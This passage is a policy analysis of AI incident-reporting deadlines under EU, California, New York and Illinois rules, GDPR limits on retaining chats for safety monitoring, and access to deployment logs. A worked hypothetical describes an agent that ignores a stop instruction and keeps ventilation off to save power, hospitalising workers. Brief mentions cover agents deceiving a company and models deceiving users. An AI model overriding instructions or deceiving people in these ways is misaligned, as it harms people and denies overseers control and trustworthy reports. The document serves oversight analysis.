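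The definitions would probably lead to different results for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The Code's five-day limit would probably apply because the break-in was a cyberattack. In California, because nobody was hurt, OpenAI's duty to report would depend mostly on whether the agents had deceived the company in a way that met Goodwin's last category, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about that.

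The report can be very short. Goodwin lists its contents as the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use. The deadline is 15 days from discovery, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

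Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Only officials with a specific need may see these confidential summaries. Sidley's *Cal SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers* confirms that the public cannot obtain them or the incident reports through a records request.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) found its rules on internal use nearly identical to California's, except that developers have 72 hours to report an incident. Their comparison dates from January 2026, before New York settled the law's final wording. New York also requires large developers to register with the state and renew every two years, so the regulator will know which companies it supervises.

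Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. These could provide the independent check on company reports that Kwon and Casper found missing in both California and New York. The audits' value will depend on what the auditors can see. Auditors with access to system records might find a gap like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms, which a company's written summary would not reveal.

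The table sets out the main reporting duties. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

| Rule | Who is covered | What they must report | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 (binding) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| EU Code, incidents (voluntary) | Signatories with such models | First report, updates and final report | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | First report 2 to 15 days after awareness; final report 60 days after resolution |
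| EU Code, Model Reports (voluntary) | Signatories with such models | Risk assessment and reasons for proceeding | AI Office | By release; then at least every 6 months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
| SB 53, incidents | All frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services; another appropriate authority if danger is imminent | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
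| SB 53, internal use | Large frontier developers | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Office of Emergency Services | Quarterly |
| RAISE Act, incidents | Frontier developers with models in New York | Critical safety incidents | State regulator | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| RAISE Act, internal use | Large frontier developers with models in New York | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | State regulator | Quarterly |
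| SB 315 | – | Results of an annual independent audit | – | From 2028 |

### One incident under the EU and California deadlines

Suppose a Californian developer called Ferrow has signed the Code and sells a model in Europe. A factory in Lyon uses an agent running on that model to control its ventilation. On 2 March 2027, the agent ignores an instruction to stop and keeps the fans off to save electricity. Two workers breathe fumes and are hospitalized. The factory blames a faulty valve. Ferrow's classifiers flag nothing, because they are designed to detect dangerous requests and nobody made one.

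On 1 June an investigator finds the agent's commands and writes to Ferrow, which confirms the same day that its model was involved. The incident counts as serious harm to health in the EU and as a loss of control that caused bodily injury in California. Ferrow has 15 days to report it under both sets of rules. The table compares this with a case in which Ferrow has better monitoring and notices the problem the day after it happens.

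| | Ferrow finds out on 3 March | Ferrow finds out on 1 June |
|---|---|---|
| First report due under the EU Code | 18 March | 16 June |
| Report due in California | 18 March | 16 June |
| Longest permitted time from injury to report | 16 days | 106 days |
| Agent's transcript, if Ferrow deletes content after 30 days | Available | Deleted two months earlier |

If one of the workers had died, the EU deadline in the second case would be 11 June, while California's would stay the same. If Ferrow realised on 1 June that the agent was about to injure people at another factory, it would have to alert an appropriate authority in California by the next day. If Ferrow resolved the incident on 20 July, it would have to send the AI Office an update by 14 July and a final report by 18 September.

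By then, Ferrow could no longer examine the inputs that led the agent to ignore the instruction. The Code allows a company to record that it does not yet have some of the required information. California doesn't require the report to include the inputs, so Ferrow could comply fully there without any of the transcript.

The reporting deadlines therefore do not reward early detection. The slow version of Ferrow files three months later and still meets both deadlines, and a company that never learned of the incident would never have to file. New York's shorter deadline probably has the same weakness, since the governor's office described it as 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred.

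Other duties partly make up for this. Article 55 requires companies to "keep track of" incidents, and signatories promise to look for them in police reports, news coverage and social media. In California, a large developer must publish how it identifies incidents, and the state can penalise it for not following its own published framework. A company that made no effort to look for incidents could therefore be in breach, but one that made a reasonable effort and still took three months to find an incident probably would not be.

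At least one document given to California's legislators described the deadline differently. The Assembly committee analysis put it at 15 days from the incident, which would have made Ferrow's report due on 17 March. A deadline counted from the incident would give companies a strong reason to monitor closely, but it would also punish them for incidents they could not have known about. Requiring the date of discovery in every report would be fairer. California already asks for the date of the incident, so regulators could calculate how long each company took to notice and compare companies over time.

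### What the GDPR allows a developer to keep

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to chats that contain personal data about people in the EU. Three of its principles limit safety monitoring:

- Purpose limitation: a company must collect data for specific, stated purposes and may not reuse it in ways incompatible with them.
- Data minimisation: it may process only the data it needs for those purposes.
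- Storage limitation: it may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as it needs to.

Purpose limitation matters most when one team wants data that another collected. If a developer tells users that it checks chats for misuse, its Trust & Safety staff can use the chats for that purpose. An alignment researcher who wants to use the same chats to study deception needs either a stated purpose that covers the research or a good argument that the research is compatible with the original purpose. The GDPR treats scientific research as compatible if there are suitable safeguards, but a company's study of its own product may not always qualify.

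The GDPR's storage limitation principle sets no fixed number of days, but a developer must be able to justify the period it chooses. The possibility that chats might be useful one day is a weak justification for keeping everyone's. Keeping flagged chats for a long time, or a small random sample for three months, is easier to defend. Truly anonymous statistics fall outside the GDPR, but the developer still needs a lawful basis for processing the chats used to produce them.

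That lawful reason must be one of six legal bases, and several fit safety monitoring poorly. Consent works badly because an attacker would refuse it and any user can withdraw it. A company can rely on its contract with the user only for processing necessary to provide the service, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of EU privacy regulators, interprets this narrowly. Protecting someone's life could justify an emergency call about one user, but is unlikely to cover routine scanning of millions of users.

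A legal obligation is another possible basis, but it must come from EU or member state law. SB 53 therefore does not qualify, nor does a voluntary code, which is not an obligation. Article 55 is binding, and a developer could cite it as the basis for keeping the records it needs for an incident report. It would be harder to argue that such a general provision requires the company to store every chat.

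That leaves legitimate interests as the most likely basis for ordinary safety monitoring. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 on AI models sets out a three-step test. The company must have a lawful and clearly defined interest, must need the data to pursue it, and must show that users' rights do not outweigh it. The EDPB gives improved cybersecurity as an example of an interest that could qualify. Because the second step favours less intrusive methods, a developer that could find a pattern with automated checks would struggle to justify having staff read all the chats.

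The opinion does not cover sensitive data such as health information, for which the GDPR requires an additional justification. This is a serious problem for a classifier that looks for signs of psychosis or suicidal plans, because its output is arguably health information about a particular person. Explicit consent would be one justification, but someone in crisis may never have given it.

Regulators have enforced the GDPR against AI developers mostly over training. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT, partly because it saw no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data to train the model. OpenAI made changes and restored the service the following month. The case did not settle how long a developer may keep chats to look for misuse.

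The GDPR and the AI rules do not directly contradict each other. Other EU law takes precedence over the Code's rules on incident reports and records, and signatories may redact reports to comply with that law. But the GDPR gives developers a reason to delete unflagged chats early, and neither the AI Act nor the Code sets a minimum period for keeping them. Deletion will therefore usually look safer to a developer's lawyers unless a court orders preservation, as one did for OpenAI in 2025.

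### Assessments that go out of date

In a comparison published at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Kwon and Casper argue that regulators still treat AI models too much like ordinary products. A company tests an ordinary product, sells it, and then tests the next version, but an internal model may have no clear release date. Engineers can retrain it on company code, connect it to new tools, or combine it with other models, so one assessed model can become several different ones.

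In one example, a company assesses an internal system in January and changes it daily throughout February. By March the system may have very different abilities, but the company has disclosed nothing new because it considers each change minor. A quarterly summary describes the system only at a single point in time and leaves out the test data behind that description. Laws in California and New York require companies to review risk before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word.

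The EU's approach is better suited to this problem, because a change in a model's abilities or tools can require a new assessment at any time. But the company decides whether a change is important enough to require one. Suppose it reassesses a model only when an update raises its score on a hacking test by at least 10%, and each weekly update raises the score by 2%. After 12 weeks the score is about 27% higher, but no update has triggered a review. If the company instead compared each version with the last one it fully assessed, the fifth update would trigger a review.

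Under METR's example framework, a company would run lighter tests whenever effective computing power doubled, before it gave a model new tools or opened it to new teams, and before it used the model for significant internal operations. METR does not present this as enough to make the risks acceptable, but the example shows that companies can run regular checks without waiting for a release or the end of a quarter.

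Kwon and Casper are right that summaries are a poor substitute for access. They point out that inspectors at US nuclear plants work on site and can see monitoring data in real time. The rules described here give no AI regulator comparable access to internal deployment. The METR staff embedded at Anthropic since October 2026 come closer, but they are there at Anthropic's invitation.

### Access for a company's own safety staff

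Neither Article 55 nor SB 53 gives a developer's own safety staff a right to see telemetry. New York's rules, as Kwon and Casper describe them, don't include one either, and the audits under SB 315 are for outsiders.

The EU Code comes closest to giving safety staff access to deployment logs. Signatories promise that the people responsible for managing systemic risk will have suitable resources, including "access to information and knowledge". They also promise to keep some of that responsibility separate from research and product development. A head of safety could cite the promise of resources when asking for logs, but it is voluntary and does not mention logs, and the company decides what is suitable.

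In California, according to ZwillGen, a developer may not stop covered employees from disclosing information if the employees have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities endanger the public or that it has broken the law. Kwon and Casper note that this protection covers staff responsible for addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and that large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates on each investigation. They found no equivalent protection in New York's law.

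These protections help someone who already has evidence, but a researcher who suspects that a deployed model is deceiving users may need the transcripts to establish reasonable cause. The company can lawfully refuse to provide them, and could cite data minimisation to justify the refusal.

The Code already requires signatories to describe to the AI Office the access they give their internal evaluation teams, but this requirement concerns model testing. A modest change that would help is to also require them to list which safety teams can open deployment logs and how often the company has refused a request for access. The AI Office could then ask about a refusal before an incident happened.
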